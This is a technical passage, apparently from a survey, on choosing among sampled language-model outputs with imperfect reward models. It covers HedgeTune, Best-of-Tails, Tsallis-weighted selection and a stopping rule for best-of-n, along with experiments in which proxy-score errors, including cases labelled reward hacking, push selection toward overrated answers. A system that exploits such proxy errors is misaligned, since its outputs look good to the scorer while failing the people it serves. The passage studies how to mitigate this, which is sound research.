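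Khalaf and colleagues show that Best-of-Poisson nearly matches exponential tilting when scores are uniform. If the two have the same average score, their KL divergences from the base differ by at most 0.007 nats. Best-of-n is nearly as close. At an average score of 0.90, best-of-9 exceeds the tilt's divergence by about 0.006 nats, and Best-of-Poisson exceeds it by about 0.0001. The practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that μ can take any positive value, whereas n must be a whole number.

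Best-of-Poisson has been described as an approximation to training with a KL penalty. This is accurate when the penalty objective uses ranks, but not when it uses raw scores with a few extreme values. The optimal weights for that objective can then far exceed μ + 1, the largest weight Best-of-Poisson can give.

To choose the setting, the same paper introduces an algorithm called HedgeTune. It looks for the point at which a small change in the setting no longer changes the average true value. With Q(u) again the average true value at rank u, the condition for best-of-n is

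∫₀¹ Q(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0.

The integrand contains the derivative of the weight n·u^(n−1) with respect to n. This derivative is negative for ranks below exp(−1/n) and positive above, so raising n moves probability from outputs below that rank to outputs above it. At n = 100 the dividing rank is 0.990. At the best n, the outputs gaining probability have the same average true value as those losing it. For Best-of-Poisson, the integrand is the product of Q, the weight and u − 1 + u/(μu + 1). For soft best-of-n at a fixed n, the algorithm searches for the β at which the within-pool covariance between true value and score, averaged over pools, is zero.

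HedgeTune doesn't need access to the language model, but it needs both proxy and true scores for a sample of outputs. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the true scores once, from a language-model judge or a reward model too expensive for regular use. If the sample is too small to include the rare errors that matter, the estimated best n will be too high.

The algorithm also relies on their theorem that the average true value reverses direction at most once. That theorem can't hold for every bounded true value. Suppose answers ranked between 0.3 and 0.8 are correct, as are the top 1 percent, and the rest are wrong. The accuracy of best-of-n is then 0.8^n − 0.3^n + 1 − 0.99^n:

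| n | 1 | 2 | 15 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51% | 57% | 18% | 63% |

The curve reverses twice, and the condition also holds near n = 15, where accuracy is lowest. A single reversal is guaranteed if Q reverses at most once, as the later analysis by Gui and colleagues implies. Otherwise, a developer should compute the whole curve instead of looking for one solution.

Khalaf and colleagues ran two sets of experiments:

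- In the first, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt. The researchers set the true score equal to the proxy score except among the top-scoring responses, where they made it fall as the proxy score rose. With 5 percent of responses affected, soft best-of-n with a tuned β achieved an average true score about 10 percent higher than best-of-n, starting at about 50 draws.
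- In the second, a larger reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true scores, and small Pythia models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons served as proxies. In half of the conditions, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson showed a rise and fall, tuning n or μ found the peak. Soft best-of-n with a tuned β reached the peak value without the later decline. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best choice was the base distribution.

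The 10 percent gain is over best-of-n with the same number of draws. A developer with enough true scores to tune β could instead use them to choose a smaller n, as in the second experiment. Both experiments concern ordinary errors. In the first, the true score fell gradually as rank improved within the top 5 percent of responses, so choosing a slightly lower-ranked response often helped. A few isolated responses with enormous scores would have been chosen from nearly every pool that contained them, unless the scores were first converted to ranks.

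### Adapting the penalty to each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* chooses a different weight function for each prompt, using a family of penalties that runs from KL to chi-squared. The Tsallis divergence of order a is

(base average of w^a − 1) / (a − 1).

It approaches the KL divergence as a approaches 1 and equals the chi-squared divergence at a = 2. The corresponding weights in the paper are proportional to

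(1 + (a − 1)·U/λ)^(1/(a−1)),

where λ is the penalty strength. For high scores they grow linearly at a = 2, like the square of the score at a = 1.5, and exponentially in the limit a = 1. The paper's symbol for the order is α, but the order is a setting of the penalty and is not the tail index.

The procedure for one prompt is:

1. Draw N outputs and divide their scores by the maximum possible score, so that they lie between 0 and 1.
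2. Take the K highest scores, with K about √N. For each, divide the distance from 1 to the (K+1)th highest score by the distance from 1 to the score itself, and average the logarithms of these ratios. This is a Hill estimate of κ.
3. Set a = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median estimate over all prompts.
4. Pick one of the N outputs with probability proportional to its weight.

A prompt with the median κ gets a = 1.5. Smaller estimates of κ give weights closer to exponential tilting, and larger ones give weights closer to linear. The paper derives this relationship from an upper bound on regret. In that analysis, exponential weights are better at finding rare high scores, but when high scores are common, the distortion they add outweighs the gain. The conclusion about common high scores depends partly on the paper leaving the cutoff ν out of the linear weights.

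No weight exceeds N, but within the pool the size of a score matters.

The paper calls a prompt "heavy-tailed" when κ is large, meaning that many outputs score near the maximum. About 40 percent score above 0.99 at κ = 5, compared with 1 percent at κ = 1. The paper's advice to use linear weights for heavy tails therefore doesn't transfer directly to rare, extreme errors, and the estimate can even indicate the wrong direction.

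Suppose 1,023 of 1,024 outputs score 0.01 and one overrated output scores 0.5. With K = 32, only the overrated output contributes to the estimate:

κ = log(0.99/0.5)/32 ≈ 0.021.

With κ₀ = 0.1, the order is a = 1.18, so the rule treats the prompt as light-tailed and uses steep weights. At λ = 0.05, it returns the overrated output 20 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for the linear weights 1 + U/λ and 95 percent for exponential weights.

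For unbounded Pareto scores with tail index α, the Tsallis-penalized objective has a finite optimum only if the order exceeds α/(α − 1). This follows from Hölder's inequality, which generalizes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality used earlier for chi-squared. The order must exceed 1.5 when α = 3. When α = 1.5, it must exceed 3, which is beyond the range the procedure uses, so very heavy tails would need a stronger penalty than chi-squared.

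*Best-of-Tails* tested the procedure on GSM8K, on the mathematics and chemistry questions in the MMLU benchmark, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Language models of 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters generated 4,096 answers per question, and four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters scored them. The researchers then resampled pools of up to N = 1,024 answers. In a separate test on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, another reward model supplied the true scores.

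Accuracy first improved with N under every rule. As N grew further, accuracy typically declined under best-of-n and soft best-of-n, but leveled off early under the chi-squared rule, *InferenceTimePessimism*. The adaptive rule avoided the decline and reached higher true values than the chi-squared rule. On AlpacaFarm, estimates of κ varied widely among 500 prompts, which supports using different settings for different prompts.

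The procedure worked on the tested scores, but its tail estimate uses only proxy scores, so these results don't establish that the estimate detects reward errors. Comparing the procedure with a fixed order of 1.5 for every prompt would separate the benefit of an intermediate penalty from the benefit of adapting it. The paper acknowledges that the tail estimate is noisy below 50 draws and can be wrong when the score distribution has several peaks, and that κ₀ and K need validation.

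### Stopping without labels

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* still selects the highest-scoring answer but tries to stop sampling before more draws become harmful. Its turnover formula estimates when the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one. The formula needs the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct answers and of incorrect answers, which are unknown for a new question.

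The paper's program therefore fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores drawn so far. It assumes that the component with the higher mean represents correct answers. If the lower component has the larger standard deviation, the program computes the turnover point from the fitted values. It stops once it has made at least that many draws, with a minimum of 32, and returns the highest-scoring answer.

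The size of an error can affect the fit and thus the stopping time, but the rule can't remove an overrated answer already drawn. An extreme score may also prevent early stopping. If the fit assigns it to a narrow component of its own, 30 standard deviations above the rest, the turnover formula gives about e^450 draws. The program continues to its planned limit and returns the overrated answer unless a higher score appears.

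The paper tested the assumption about the means on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per pair. The problems came from MATH, GSM8K, a set of formal proofs and a programming competition. Incorrect answers had the higher mean score in 11.1 percent of pairs. In most of these, the lower component had the smaller standard deviation, so the rule would not stop early. The harmful case, in which the rule stops although more draws would eventually help, made up 1.4 percent of pairs, and the case the rule is designed for made up 70.8 percent. Requiring the means to differ by at least 1 reduced these figures to 0.4 and 57.2 percent.

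The assumption of normal scores is weaker. For answers to MATH problems by Pythia-12B, the scores of incorrect answers passed a goodness-of-fit test for normality in 45 percent of cases with one 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and 9 percent with another. For GSM8K answers by Llama-3-8B, the scores of incorrect answers had a longer lower tail than upper tail under all six reward models. Their larger standard deviation therefore came disproportionately from low scores, which can't win under best-of-n. The normal formula can then predict a harmful upper tail that doesn't exist.

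The next table compares always taking 8,192 draws with stopping early, capped at 8,192 draws. "Declining cases" are those the paper classifies as reward hacking. The last accuracy column gives the best accuracy on these cases among the fixed numbers of draws tested, from 32 to 8,192.

| Reward model | All cases, fixed → stopping | Declining cases, fixed → stopping | Declining cases, best fixed n | Draws saved |
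|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% → 37.3% | 3.7% → 7.9% | 16.3% | 27.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 37.5% → 37.6% | 17.9% → 20.0% | 26.1% | 21.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 39.5% → 39.4% | 4.9% → 8.6% | 16.2% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 | 34.3% → 35.0% | 5.7% → 11.6% | 19.0% | 32.0% |

Early stopping used between a fifth and a third fewer draws with almost no change in overall accuracy. Where accuracy declined with more draws, it recovered only part of the loss. One likely reason is that the turnover formula can give a value well above the best n, as it did in the earlier example with normal scores. Stopping earlier might recover more accuracy in these cases, but it would end sampling too soon on problems where more draws help.

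The paper also compared its rule with five versions of an earlier stopping method by Kalayci and colleagues, allowing each the same average number of draws. At 32 draws per problem, all the methods had accuracies between 31.6 and 31.8 percent. At 1,024 draws, the new rule reached 33.9 percent, while the four versions of the earlier method that could use that many draws reached 31.5 to 32.2 percent.
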